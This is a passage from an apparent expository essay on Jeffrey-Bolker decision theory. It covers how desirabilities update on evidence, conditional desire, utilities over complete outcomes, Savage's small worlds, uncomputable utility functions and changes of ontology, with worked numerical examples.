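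### Evidence short of certainty

Experience often makes a proposition E more probable without making it certain. Under Jeffrey's rule for such cases, the agent keeps the same credences given E and given not-E, and changes only how much weight each set gets. Bradley extends the rule to desires. If the utilities stay fixed, the new desirability of A is an average of Des(A and E) and Des(A and not-E), weighted by the agent's new credences in E and not-E given A.

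Suppose a rumour raises Ana's credence in E from 0.5 to 0.8. Des(pain) is then −1 and Des(no pain) is about 0.79, so she still wants to avoid pain. At a credence of 0.95, the figures are about 0.43 and 0.19, so she wants to be in pain. Her desire reverses only when her credence in E passes about 0.93, because being in pain without admiration is so much worse for her than any other outcome.

Other evidence changes only an agent's conditional beliefs. Someone told Bradley that a magpie with young in its nest may dive-bomb an intruder. He became more confident that a magpie would attack if it had young, but had no reason to revise how likely he thought it was to have young. If he had conditionalized on "either it has no young or it will attack", he would have become less confident that it had young. He instead proposes Adams conditioning, named after Ernest Adams, which redistributes credence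 among the worlds where the condition holds without changing the credence in the condition itself.

Suppose Ana has her original credences and a friend tells her that if she is in pain, people will admire her. If she conditionalized on the falsity of "in pain and not admired", her credence that she will be in pain would fall from 0.3 to 0.125, as if the friend had reassured her about her health. Under Adams conditioning it stays at 0.3. Des(pain) is 1 and Des(no pain) is 2.14 either way, but her overall expectation is 2.0 under conditionalization and 1.8 under Adams conditioning. Bradley does not think Adams conditioning is always right either. If you learn that the bus would make you late, you should also become less confident that you will take it.

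### Expecting to want something more

If Ana knows that she is about to find out whether E is true, her present desires are related to the ones she may have later. E and not-E form a partition, so by Jeffrey's axiom:

Des(A) = P(E | A) × Des(A and E) + P(not-E | A) × Des(A and not-E)

By the update rule, if the agent learns E, the desirability of A becomes Des(A and E), and if she learns not-E, it becomes Des(A and not-E). So if A leaves both results possible, its present desirability is an average of these two values. The same holds for more than two possible results, as long as she will learn exactly one of them.

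The weights are her credences in E and not-E given A, which can differ from her unconditional credences. If Ana learns E, Des(pain) will be 1. If she learns not-E, she can be in pain only without admiration, so Des(pain) will be −5. Her credence in E given that she is in pain is 1/3, so the weighted average is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−5) = −3, the current value of Des(pain). Weighting by P(E), which is 0.5, would give −2.

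So Ana can predict that, on average, being in pain will have a higher desirability for her after she finds out whether E is true than it has now. This is consistent, because Des(pain) measures how well things will go if she is in pain, and being in pain is evidence against E. The average of −2 gives too much weight to the possibility that she learns E, which is less likely in the worlds where she is in pain than it is overall. Desirability differs in this respect from credence, since an agent's credence in A must equal the average of its possible later credences in A, weighted by P(E) and P(not-E).

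The two averages agree when A and E are independent. A tautology is independent of everything, so Ana cannot predict that her overall expectation will rise or fall on average. It will be 0.2 if she learns E and 1 if she learns not-E, which are equally likely and average to her current 0.6. Bolker's discounted desirability, which multiplies Des(A) by P(A), also follows the simpler average. For pain it is now −0.9, the average of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 after E and 0.4 × (−5) = −2 after not-E. Multiplying by P(A) corrects for pain being more likely after one result than after the other.

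### Two people with the same utilities

A different prior can reverse a desire without any evidence. Suppose Beth has the same utilities as Ana, but her credences, in the order of the table, are 0.40, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.56, so she expects admiration to go with pain before she has learned anything. For Beth, Des(pain) is 0.30/0.42, or about 0.71, and Des(no pain) is 0.10/0.58, or about 0.17, so unlike Ana, she wants to be in pain.

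If they both learn E, their disagreement ends, because Des(pain) is then 1 and Des(no pain) is 0 for both. Ana now thinks she has a 20 per cent chance of being in pain, and Beth about 42 per cent. These credences don't affect the two desirabilities, because there is now only one way for either of them to be in pain and only one way to be free of it. Two agents with the same utilities will share a desire for A if they agree about how A would come true if it did, and about how not-A would, even if they disagree about how likely A is.

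Weaker evidence can bring them together gradually. Suppose they both receive a series of letters like Ana's. Whatever the earlier letters were like, each new letter is nine times as likely if they are going to be in pain and admired as in any other case.

| Letters | Des(pain) for Ana | Des(pain) for Beth | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.00 | 0.71 | 3.71 |
| 1 | −0.09 | 0.97 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
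| 3 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

After three letters, Ana and Beth almost agree about how good it would be to be in pain, but Ana still wants to be free of pain and Beth still wants to be in it. The letters are equally likely in both of the outcomes without pain, so Des(no pain) is still 2.14 for Ana and 0.17 for Beth, and more letters would not change that. To agree on what they want, they would also need evidence about whether people would admire them if they were well.

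Ana and Beth could also fail to agree if Beth gave some outcome a prior of zero, because conditionalizing could never raise it, however convincing Ana found the evidence. They have to agree about the likelihoods too, because the same letters could move them apart if Beth suspected that the friend was joking. Their likelihoods for a group of worlds come from their priors over the worlds in the group, so a disagreement about what the letters mean is another difference between their priors.

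In Ana and Beth's case, further evidence could settle the matter, but sometimes no such evidence exists. Suppose they care whether people really admire them. Both assign a utility of 5 to being free of pain and really admired, and 0 to being free of pain while people perfectly pretend to admire them. Because the pretence is perfect, anything they could observe is equally likely whether the admiration is real or pretended. New evidence therefore multiplies the credence of both possibilities by the same number, so their ratio stays as it was in the prior. If Ana's credences in real and pretended admiration are in the ratio 9:1 and Beth's are 1:4, being free of pain and apparently admired will always be worth 4.5 to Ana and 1 to Beth.

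A prior has this lasting effect on an agent's desires only when the agent cares about differences that its evidence can't reveal. Someone who cared only about how other people treated her, for example, would give real and pretended admiration the same utility.

Bradley (2005), in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, reports that Jeffrey denied there was any ideal, unbiased starting point for learning about the world. If Jeffrey was right, giving both agents a supposedly neutral prior and asking what they would want then would not remove the prior's influence, because it would only replace Beth's prior with somebody else's. Ana and Beth share the same utilities for the four outcomes, and these do not depend on either prior, but their desires for anything less specific do.

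### Learning something and supposing it

The update rule uses conditional credences, which also represent supposition, so learning E and supposing E can look like the same thing. In Bradley's example, someone choosing wine for a dinner party prefers white if the hosts are serving fish and red if they are serving meat. He has both preferences before he knows what the food will be. Once he has phoned the hosts to find out, he should adopt the preference whose supposition turned out to be true.

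A conditional desire is therefore part of the agent's present state of mind, while his desire after the phone call is part of a later one. Bradley (1999), in *Conditional desirability*, insists that conditional attitudes are not the attitudes an agent is disposed to acquire on learning that the condition holds. Whether they match the attitudes he has after learning it depends on how learning it changes him. For credences, Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, gives two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for a match: the agent must now fully believe E, and his credences given E must be the same as before. Bradley proves a similar result for desires, where the agent's desires given E must stay the same. If they do, so do his credences given E, much as one can calculate credences from desirabilities.

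These conditions can fail. Bradley mentions someone who learns about the effects of heavy drinking by drinking heavily, and someone who learns that there is a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it. Either could have calmly supposed the same facts beforehand, but the experience may change their other beliefs and desires in ways that don't follow from what they have learned. One can also suppose things that one can't learn. Ana can consider how good it would be if people admired her and she never found out, but learning that this was so would make it false.

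People also suppose things in two different ways. If you suppose that you will be short of money at the end of the month, in order to plan for it, you should keep the rest of your beliefs as far as possible. If you suppose that it had rained yesterday, to work out what you would have done, you may have to give up your belief that you went for a walk, even if your feet are still sore from it. Conditional credence represents the first kind of supposition. Causal decision theory uses the second kind to evaluate acts, and its values do not follow the same update rule. In Jeffrey's smoking example, continuing to smoke has a choiceworthiness of 93.4. If the smoker learns that he will continue, his credence in the bad gene rises from 0.3 to about 0.44, and the choiceworthiness of continuing falls to 90.8, which was already its desirability. Schwarz shows that when an agent learns that it will perform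 an act, the act's choiceworthiness always becomes equal to its desirability.

### Bradley's conditional desirability

On the fixed scale, the desirability of A given E is Des(A and E), which includes whatever is good or bad about E itself. Bradley prefers to leave that out:

Des(A | E) = Des(A and E) − Des(E) + Des(T)

If Des(T) is zero, this is the difference A makes once E is given. Schwarz illustrates the idea with two independent things, each worth $5 to you. Together they are worth $10, but if you already had one, you would pay only $5 for the other.

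Bradley supports the formula with an argument about trading. Suppose you would pay $12 for A and E together, but only $5 for E and then $5 for A given E. A trader could sell you the pair for $12 and buy back the two parts for $10, and you would lose $2. Bradley has the trader sell the parts and buy back the pair, which would cost the trader money, but the argument works with the trades reversed. He admits the argument is rough, since nobody can buy and sell the truth of a proposition, and the value of money changes with wealth.

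Both formulas rank propositions the same way on any single supposition, because they differ only by an amount that depends on E. They can disagree when the propositions are evaluated on different suppositions. With Ana's original credences, being in pain given E has a desirability of 1 on the fixed scale, and being free of pain given that nobody admires her has a desirability of 0. Bradley's measure, with Des(T) set to zero, reverses the order, giving 0.8 and about 1.67. The orders differ because the fixed scale measures how good her whole situation would be in each case, while Bradley's measures how much better or worse the pain, or its absence, would make it.

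Bradley also argues that his measure gives a better account of when two desires are independent. If A and E are worth $5 each and neither affects the value of the other, the value of A should be the same whether or not we suppose E. When we suppose E, the value of A stays at $5 on his measure but rises to $10 on the fixed scale, which makes A appear to depend on E. His other example is someone who decides to get fit and comes to like the idea of a long walk to work. This need not change how much she would like to phone her mother during the walk, but on the fixed scale the desirability of the phone call given the walk would have to rise.

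Joyce prefers a measure of the whole situation because he thinks an agent needs it to compare acts. In his example, you are choosing between birdwatching and surfing and don't know whether your friend will bring binoculars or a wetsuit. Joyce thinks you have to compare how good it would be for your friend to bring binoculars supposing you go birdwatching with how good it would be supposing you go surfing. Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, replies that you can evaluate combinations such as "birdwatching with binoculars" and "surfing with binoculars" directly, from your current perspective, and average them using the probabilities that go with each act. They agree about which act you should choose, and Bradley accepts that measures of the whole situation can be useful. Schwarz thinks our ordinary idea of conditional desire is too vague to make either measure the correct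 one.

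## Utility over complete outcomes as the fundamental layer

Ana and Beth differ in whether they want to be in pain, but they assign the same utilities to the four combinations of pain and admiration. Changing their credences would not change those utilities. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz treats such utilities as the part of an agent's goals that does not depend on belief. If he is right, the utilities of complete outcomes are fundamental, and every other desirability derives from them and the agent's credences.

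### Uniform utility

A proposition has uniform utility for an agent if every way it could be true is equally good for her. Suppose Ana cared only about being free of pain, and pain were all-or-nothing. Being free of pain would then have uniform utility, and so would being in pain. If she also cares about admiration, neither does, because each is better for her with admiration than without it. The four combinations of having or lacking pain and admiration still have uniform utility.

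These combinations are Ana's complete outcomes. Each settles everything she cares about, and exactly one of them must be true, so together they form a partition. A complete outcome can leave open anything the agent doesn't care about, perhaps tomorrow's weather. To take a case from Schwarz's exercises, someone who cared only about whether a certain person in India was happy would have just two complete outcomes.

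The desirability of a proposition is the average utility of the worlds in which it is true, weighted by the agent's credences. Changing the credences can therefore move it anywhere between the lowest and highest of those utilities. For being in pain, that range is −5 to 1, and the desirability of pain for Ana rose from −3 to 1 when she learned that pain and admiration would go together. A complete outcome has only one utility, so credences have no effect on its desirability.

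### Any credences with any utilities

Schwarz claims that any credence function is compatible with any assignment of utilities to complete outcomes. Jeffrey's axiom links the desirability of "A or B" to the desirabilities of A and B. No complete outcome is a disjunction of others, so the axiom does not constrain their utilities.

We can confirm this by constructing the desirabilities. Let C1 to Cn be the complete outcomes, choose any numbers u1 to un as their utilities, and choose any credence function P. For every proposition A with a credence above zero, define:

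Des(A) = P(C1 | A) × u1 + … + P(Cn | A) × un

If A and B are incompatible, the probability of each outcome given "A or B" is an average of its probabilities given A and given B, with weights P(A | A or B) and P(B | A or B). Multiplying each outcome's probability by its utility and summing gives Jeffrey's axiom. If A is one of the complete outcomes, that outcome has probability 1 given A, so Des(A) is the utility we chose for it. The construction works for any P and any list of utilities.

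We can't choose the desirabilities of less specific propositions so freely, because together they reveal the agent's credences.

The construction supports Hume's view that belief and basic desire are independent, but only in the sense that any combination of the two is consistent. It does not show that every combination is sensible or possible for a human being. It also requires u to be defined for outcomes with zero credence, which have no desirability under Jeffrey's definition.

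### Derived values that are not instrumental

Being admired is a disjunction of two complete outcomes, admiration with pain and admiration without it. Its value for Ana is derived, because it would fall if she started to think that admiration would probably come with pain. But being admired is not a means to either outcome, just as having a picnic in one of two convenient parks is not a means to having it in a particular one.

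Under this classification, the desirability of admiration is derived, which is odd because admiration is one of the two things Ana cares about for its own sake. Only combinations that specify both pain and admiration have fundamental value. This leaves open whether she also has basic desires for single features, from which the four utilities arise.

### How much an outcome has to include

Four outcomes are enough for Ana because she cares about so little. Schwarz describes a more realistic person, Emily, who can't decide between a red mug and a blue one and arbitrarily buys the red one. Someone then offers her £1 to swap it for the blue one, and she refuses. If outcomes included only her mug and her money, no utilities would fit this behaviour. If she valued the mugs equally, she would take the pound, and if she valued the red one more, she would not have been undecided at first. An outcome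 therefore has to include whether she gave up something she owned.

In another of his examples, from the economist Amartya Sen, a man chooses the medium slice of cake when offered a small, medium or large one, but the small slice when offered only a small or medium one. Here the description of an outcome has to include which slices he turned down. Such additions are reasonable, since people care about loss and seeming greedy. But they make it hard to find evidence against utility over complete outcomes, because a longer description can fit almost any pattern of choice.

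Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, raises the opposite worry, that no description of an outcome may be long enough. He was discussing a proposal that social preferences should reflect what people want but not their beliefs about probabilities. This requires outcomes whose value to a person does not depend on those beliefs. But the value of a refreshing swim with friends depends on how likely the swimmer thinks she is to get cramp, and the value of swimming and getting cramp depends on how likely she thinks she is to drown.

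Broome calls this objection strong but not necessarily conclusive, because complete possible worlds could serve as outcomes. A possible world settles everything, including whether the swimmer drowns, so no belief about what might follow could affect its value. But nobody can consider a possible world in full detail, so if only whole worlds qualify as outcomes, fundamental values attach to things no one has ever thought about individually.

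### Small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), built a theory of choice around a fixed set of outcomes, which he called consequences. States describe what is outside the agent's control, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, discuss Savage's example of a man, whom they call John, finishing an omelette that his wife started. She has already broken five good eggs into a bowl, and a sixth egg on the table may be rotten.

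| Act | If the sixth egg is good | If the sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, and five good eggs wasted |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, and one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash |

Savage called a simplified situation like this a small world. John abstracts it from everything else he believes, and treats its consequences as if they settled all that matters. But the value of a six-egg omelette can depend on facts the small world leaves out. Suppose John is expecting guests, and the omelette is worth 10 to him if they come and 4 if they don't. If his credence that they will come is 0.5, the omelette is worth 7 to him. If he learns they have cancelled, its value drops to 4. The omelette's value serves as a utility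 in the small world, but it is a desirability that depends on his beliefs about the larger one.

The simplification is harmless as long as nothing in the small problem bears on what John has left out. If finding the sixth egg rotten would make him doubt the other five, a five-egg omelette would be worth less to him when the sixth egg is rotten than when it is good. A single number for each consequence would then misrepresent what he wants.

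Savage's theory also assumes that for every consequence there is a constant act, which produces that consequence in every state. Gaifman and Liu point out that one such act would make a good six-egg omelette out of five good eggs and a rotten one. John would have to rank this miraculous act alongside his real options. Gaifman and Liu prove that the theory needs only two constant acts of unequal value if each act has only finitely many possible consequences. In their view, Savage accepted the stronger assumption in order to make consequences completely independent of states. He built this independence into his theory, so the theory is not evidence that real agents have state-independent outcomes.

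### Propositions that always divide further

The Jeffrey-Bolker theory starts from an algebra of propositions, a collection that contains the negation of each of its members and the disjunction of any two. It has no separate set of consequences. Bolker's version assumes that the algebra is atomless, meaning that every proposition in it except the contradiction divides into two more specific propositions that could each be true. For example, swimming divides into swimming with cramp and swimming without it, and swimming with cramp divides according to whether the swimmer drowns. Because this process never ends, no proposition in the algebra describes a single possible world.

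Broome concludes that no proposition in such an algebra can serve as an outcome, with a value independent of probability judgments. That follows only if the agent cares about endless detail, as one of his own examples shows. He takes propositions to be sets of numbers between 0 and 1, and one person in the example has a utility of −1 for every number below a half and 1 for every number above it. We can divide "the number is below a half" forever, but every part has a desirability of −1, so the proposition has uniform utility and is a complete outcome in Schwarz's sense.

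Some ordinary agents have no complete outcomes in their algebra. Suppose an heir will receive some share of an estate, anywhere from none to all of it, and always prefers a larger share to a smaller one. We can divide any proposition about her share that has a credence above zero into a range of larger shares and a range of smaller ones, and she will prefer the larger. None of these propositions has uniform utility, so none is a complete outcome.

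### Recovering a utility function from desirabilities

The heir's desirabilities may still determine a utility for each exact share. To find it, we can use the product of credence and desirability, written Q:

Q(A) = P(A) × Des(A)

Multiplying Jeffrey's axiom by P(A or B) shows why this product, Q, adds up over incompatible propositions, as probabilities do. So Q is a measure like P, except that it can be negative, and desirability is Q divided by P. Broome sets out a theorem by Bolker that derives both measures from preferences. If an agent's ranking of the propositions in a complete atomless algebra obeys Bolker's axioms, there are a probability measure P and a measure Q such that the agent ranks A at least as high as B exactly when Q(A)/P(A) ≥ Q(B)/P(B). Other pairs of measures can represent the same ranking. The method doesn't require assigning utilities to worlds first.

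When there are finitely many complete outcomes, the utility of each is its Q divided by its P. For Ana's four outcomes, in the order of her table, Q is 0.1, 1.5, −1 and 0. Dividing these by her credences of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 gives her original utilities of 1, 5, −5 and 0.

For the heir, we have to find the utility of an exact share by taking smaller and smaller ranges. Suppose she thinks all shares equally likely, and the desirability of a share between a and b is a + b. Then Q for that range is (b − a) × (a + b), or b² − a². A share between 0.5 and 0.7 has a desirability of 1.2, one between 0.5 and 0.6 has 1.1, and one between 0.5 and 0.51 has 1.01. These numbers approach 1, which is the utility of a share of exactly 0.5. In general, the utility of a share x is u(x) = 2x, which is the density of Q with respect to P, or the amount of Q per unit of probability at each point. Averaging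 u over any range gives the range's desirability.

The Radon-Nikodym theorem, a standard result in measure theory, states when such a function exists. The propositions must be sets of points, and the collection must include the union of any infinite list of them. P and Q must be countably additive, which means that they add up over infinite lists of incompatible propositions as well as finite ones. Q must also be finite, and must be zero whenever P is. There is then a function u over points such that, for every A with a credence above zero:

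Des(A) = (1/P(A)) × ∫ u dP, taken over the points in A

The integral is the continuous version of the sum in Jeffrey's definition. Two functions that satisfy this equation can differ only on a set of points with probability zero.

Bolker's axioms guarantee two of these conditions. The axioms place "A or B" strictly between A and B in desirability whenever one is better than the other. If B had a credence of zero, "A or B" would instead be as desirable as A. As Broome explains, only the contradiction can therefore have a credence of zero, and similar reasoning shows that Q cannot be infinite.

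Countable additivity is easier to dispute. Savage did not require credences to be countably additive because, according to Gaifman and Liu, he thought a rational agent might not grasp such a sophisticated mathematical idea. Zoltan Domotor's *Axiomatization of Jeffrey utilities* gives conditions for a Jeffrey-style representation whose measure is only finitely additive. Without countable additivity, an agent can satisfy Jeffrey's axiom without having a utility function over points.

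For example, suppose someone is certain to push a button on exactly one day, with a credence of 1/2 in the first day, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on. Consider only sets of days that are finite or that leave out finitely many days. Let Q be 0 for the finite sets and 1 for the others. Q is additive over any finite list of disjoint sets, so the desirabilities obey Jeffrey's axiom. Each day has a desirability of 0, so any utility function over days would have to assign 0 to every day. But the proposition that the push comes on some day has a desirability of 1, so the agent values the push without valuing it on any particular day. Anyone who finds this incoherent has a reason to require that Q be countably additive.

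Where the density exists, the case for a clean division also applies to agents like the heir, whose algebra contains no complete outcomes. We can combine u(x) = 2x with different credences, as we did with Ana's four utilities. Suppose the heir comes to expect a large share, so that her credence is spread in proportion to x instead of evenly. The desirability of getting more than half the estate rises from 1.5 to about 1.56, while the utility of each exact share stays the same.

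The heir did not need this function to have her preferences, though. We built it from desirabilities she already had, and the theorem gives no reason to think that she represents it or could calculate it. She may not be able to think about the points either. Mathematicians can represent any algebra of propositions as sets of points, where each point is a complete and consistent set of answers to every question the algebra can express. But the general proof that there are enough such points does not construct them.

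### Utilities that no program can compute

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski argues that a theory of rational preference should not begin with a function over worlds. He opposes a view he calls reductive utility, which holds that a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, that an agent's preferences are a function from worlds to numbers, and that a computer program could calculate this function to any desired accuracy. Demski later admitted that he had made the view more extreme than it needed to be. Still, the requirement that the function be computable is tempting, since it is hard to see how an agent could be guided by values it cannot work out.

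His example against it is a button that is worth 10 if you push it on any day and −10 if you never do. We can write each world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 for the day you push the button and a 0 for every other day. A program can search the string and output 10 when it finds a 1, but if you never push the button, the search never ends. No other program can avoid this problem, because it would have to answer after reading finitely many digits, and a 1 could still come later.

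An agent with these preferences can still update its expectations easily, even though no program can compute its utility function. Suppose your credence is 1/4 that you will never push the button, 3/8 that you will push it on the first day and 3/16 on the second, halving each day after that. Your initial expectation is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−10) = 5. After n days without a push, your credence that you will ever push it is 3/(3 + 2ⁿ), so your expectation falls to 2 after one day, about −1.4 after two and about −4.5 after three. Pushing the button is worth 10 on any day, so you would push it immediately.

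Demski would go further and drop the function. He favours an approach based on logical induction, which assigns probabilities to claims, including unproved mathematical ones, and revises them so that other reasoners cannot easily exploit them through bets. Utility would become an uncertain quantity that the agent keeps estimating. He concedes that if delay had some benefit, such an agent might put off pushing the button for ever while still believing that it would eventually push it.

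In a review of the post, Vanessa Kosoy doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions and argues that the Jeffrey-Bolker theory does not make them easy to handle. Suppose someone chooses a computer program at random and pushes the button on day n if the program stops after n steps. You can calculate the probability of any finite run of days by working through the possible programs for that many steps. But the probability that the button is ever pushed is the probability that a random program eventually stops. No program can compute this number, known as Chaitin's constant, to arbitrary accuracy. If the constant is c, your overall expectation is 20c − 10, so no program can compute that to arbitrary accuracy either.

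Whether an agent can compute its desirabilities therefore depends on both its credences and the framework. The two examples count against the claim that agents store a function from worlds to numbers and work out their desires by averaging it. They don't affect the definition of fundamental value, since such a function can be independent of credence even if nobody can compute it. Demski finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function even approximately, and easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions. This is his impression, and he gives no evidence about how brains work.

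### Outcomes that the agent rules out

Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, prefer the Jeffrey-Bolker theory to Savage's for a different reason. They treat an agent as part of the world it thinks about, so they want a theory to represent every proposition the agent can seriously consider, including propositions about its own acts and beliefs, which they call richness. The theory should also leave out anything the agent considers impossible, which they call austerity.

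They argue that Savage's theory fails on both counts. His agent has no credence in her own acts, because acts and states belong to separate sets. She also has to rank every function from states to consequences, including an act that would bring nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, "I will pick up the pen" is a proposition like any other, and the agent doesn't have to consider the bizarre act.

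One reader of the post commented that Savage's theory can also be rich if we broaden what counts as a state, an act or a consequence. Another objected that something with probability zero can still be possible. For example, a physical constant may have some exact value even if every exact value has probability zero. An atomless algebra avoids this difficulty by leaving out exact values, as it does for the heir's share.

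Austerity also causes trouble for the claim that any credences can go with any utilities. When Ana learned that people would admire her if and only if she was in pain, her credence in being both free of pain and admired fell to zero. An austere algebra would no longer contain that outcome, so she could not rank it. Yet it seems she would still like it best. To allow for this, a defender of the clean division has to let u cover outcomes that the agent rules out. Otherwise, the set of outcomes an agent can rank would depend on what she believes, even if belief never changed the utility of any outcome in the set.

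In a reply below the post, one of the three accepts that austerity excludes some comparisons of this kind and regards that as an advantage. Suppose you choose one of two rooms and then find out that the other contained $100. Thinking that you should have chosen it may be useful because it teaches you about similar choices in future. This is a plausible account of regret when choices recur, but it explains Ana's attitude less well, because she may never again think that she could have admiration without pain.

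### Changes of ontology

A change of belief can also expand an agent's ontology, its account of what kinds of thing the world contains, and so add to the outcomes it distinguishes. If utility is a function of the positions of quarks, someone who values beauty needs a function that identifies what is beautiful from those positions. She would also have to redefine it whenever physicists replaced quarks with something else. Demski would rather start from whatever the agent can think about. Chairs and quarks then have equal standing, because the agent infers both from experience. One can always add something new to a description.

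The difficulty arises even without physics. Suppose Ana learns that what she calls pain covers two conditions, one she would remember and one she would forget. She had treated being in pain and not admired as a complete outcome with a utility of −5. She now assigns −8 to the version she would remember and −2 to the one she would forget. If she thinks the two equally likely, the old outcome still has a desirability of −5. If she becomes 90 per cent confident that she would remember the pain, it falls to −7.4, so a value that looked fundamental now depends on her credences.

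One could say that the −5 was a derived value all along, because Ana cared about memory before she had thought about it, or that she has acquired a new fundamental value. The definition of a complete outcome does not settle which is right, because it refers to what the agent cares about, which is the point in doubt. Her earlier preferences may not settle it either, since infinitely many pairs of numbers average to −5.

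The density of Q doesn't solve this problem. Before the discovery, each point specifies facts about pain and admiration, and afterwards it also specifies facts about memory. The theorem gives one utility function for the old algebra and another for the new one. The new function will average out to the old one if Ana keeps her old credences and desirabilities for the old propositions, but the theorem doesn't require her to keep them.

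Kosoy agrees that changes of ontology are a real problem but thinks the Jeffrey-Bolker theory offers at most a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how the agent revises their desirabilities in response to observations, and include proofs that the method gives useful guidance. She also doesn't think we have to give up utility functions. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, the approach she points to, keeps a utility function but replaces ordinary expectations with a kind suited to agents whose uncertainty does not fit a single probability function. She acknowledges that this approach has drawbacks too.

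Another response is to define utility over the things the agent already cares about, such as people and their welfare, and to treat physics as a more detailed account of how those things behave. Discovering a new particle would then leave Ana's four outcomes unchanged. But this would not protect her values from the discovery about memory, because that discovery divides one of the categories she used to express them.

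## Basic desires for particular features of the world

If someone asked Ana what she values, she would probably say that she wants to be free of pain and wants people to admire her, rather than list four combinations with a number for each. Yet only the complete outcomes had a value for her that did not depend on her beliefs. If her basic desires are for single features, such as being free of pain, we should be able to say how much she values each feature and how these values combine to produce the four utilities.

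### Adding up goals

In "Intrinsic Utility Analysis", a chapter of *Decision Space*, Weirich (2001) calculates an option's utility from the agent's goals. For example, reading *War and Peace* may achieve the goal of absorbing a great novel but frustrate the goal of painting the house. The utility of reading the book is the sum of the goals' weights, positive for those it achieves and negative for those it frustrates.

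The weights can't be desirabilities, because the desirability of being free of pain includes everything Ana expects to come with it. Weirich instead uses intrinsic utility, which assesses only the intrinsic features of what the agent wants. In *Separability*, a later chapter of his lecture notes, Schwarz calls a similar quantity a subvalue. If you can afford £600 a month in rent, a rent of £300 has a high subvalue for you, since you would rather pay less for the same flat. But renting a £300 flat may have low desirability, because you would expect a flat at that price to be tiny or damp.

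Suppose Carl values freedom from pain at 5 and admiration at 6, and having neither has a utility of −5. By addition, freedom from pain alone has a utility of 0, admiration alone 1, and both together 6. The desirability of any proposition X for Carl is then:

Des(X) = −5 + 5 × P(free of pain | X) + 6 × P(admired | X)

Carl's beliefs determine how likely he thinks each desire is to be satisfied if X is true, but they don't affect the weights of 5 and 6. If everyone were like Carl, we could describe fundamental values as a short list of features, each with a fixed weight.

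### Which values to count

Adding up values requires knowing which ones to add, because a single world satisfies many overlapping desires. Philosophers have studied this problem for intrinsic value, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake". These philosophers usually study what is good, while decision theorists study what an agent wants, but both have to avoid counting the same value twice.

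In an example from *Towards an Account of Basic Final Value* (Perrine, 2023), A is worth 10, B and C are worth nothing, and W is the state of affairs in which all three hold. The parts of W include "A and B" and "A and C", which are each worth 10 because they contain A. Adding the values of all the parts gives 30, although W should be worth only 10.

Gilbert Harman raised a similar problem about instrumental value in 1967. In Perrine's version, George drinks a beer after work. As a result he feels some pleasure, he feels some pleasure in his beer, and he feels a great deal of pleasure in his beer. Each of these seems good for its own sake, but George has had only one pleasant experience. Counting all three would exaggerate how useful drinking the beer was.

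The usual solution is to count only basic values. Something has non-basic value if it is good for its own sake, but only because of its connection to other things that are. For example, a visit to relatives may be good because of the conversations during it. The conversations are parts of the visit, not effects of it, so the visit's value is not instrumental. Hedonists need the same distinction. If they said that only states of pure pleasure were good, they would have to deny any value to a pleasant evening with friends, because the evening also includes wine and a card game.

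Philosophers disagree about what makes a value basic. Warren Quinn proposed in 1974 that basic value belongs to logically simple propositions that place an individual on a scale such as happiness or virtue. Perrine thinks this is too strict. Some philosophers hold that the value of pleasure depends partly on whether the person deserves it, and on that view, what has basic value may be a combination of pleasure and desert. Michael Zimmerman's account implies that nothing with basic value has a part that is also good for its own sake. Perrine objects with the example of Tully, who acts kindly and with an amount of benevolence that suits the act. If this has basic value, the less specific fact that he acted kindly with some benevolence is presumably good too, and it seems to be part of the more specific fact.

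Perrine's own account, which builds on work by Fred Feldman, requires the right amount of information. "George greatly enjoyed his beer on a Tuesday" contains too much, because the day makes no difference to how pleased one should be. "George got some pleasure from his beer" contains too little, because learning that he greatly enjoyed it would change how pleased one should be.

It is less clear whether "Ana is free of pain" contains enough information. Learning that people also admire her would make the news better, perhaps only because admiration is a separate good, as it is for Carl, or perhaps because admiration changes how much freedom from pain is worth.

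### When features interact

For Ana, the two values do not simply add.

| | Not admired | Admired | Added by admiration |
|---|---|---|---|
| In pain | −5 | 1 | 6 |
| Free of pain | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Added by freedom from pain | 5 | 4 | |

Let q be Ana's credence that people will admire her, and suppose it is the same whether or not she is in pain. Freedom from pain adds 5 if people don't admire her and 4 if they do, so its expected contribution is 5 × (1 − q) + 4 × q, or 5 − q. This falls from 4.6 when q is 0.4 to 4.1 when q is 0.9. Ana wants freedom from pain for itself, not as a means to admiration or a sign of it, but how much it is worth to her still depends on what she believes. So wanting something for its own sake is not enough to make it a fundamental value, if fundamental values must be independent of belief.

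With Ana's original credences, being free of pain is about 5.14 better than being in pain. This is more than either 4 or 5 because her credence in admiration is higher if she is free of pain (3/7) than if she is in pain (1/3). About 4.67 of the 5.14 comes from freedom from pain itself, with the chance of admiration held at 1/3, and about 0.48 comes from the higher chance of admiration.

Someone who wants to keep a list of fixed weights can add another item to it. Here are three ways to do so.

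| Utility before anything is added | Free of pain | Admired | Extra item |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5 | 6 | −1 for having both |
| −4 | 4 | 5 | −1 for having neither |
| −4.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | −0.5 for having both or neither |

All three lists produce Ana's four utilities exactly, but they differ in how much value they give to freedom from pain in itself. We can't use her preferences to choose between them, because the lists match on the value of every outcome and therefore on every desirability.

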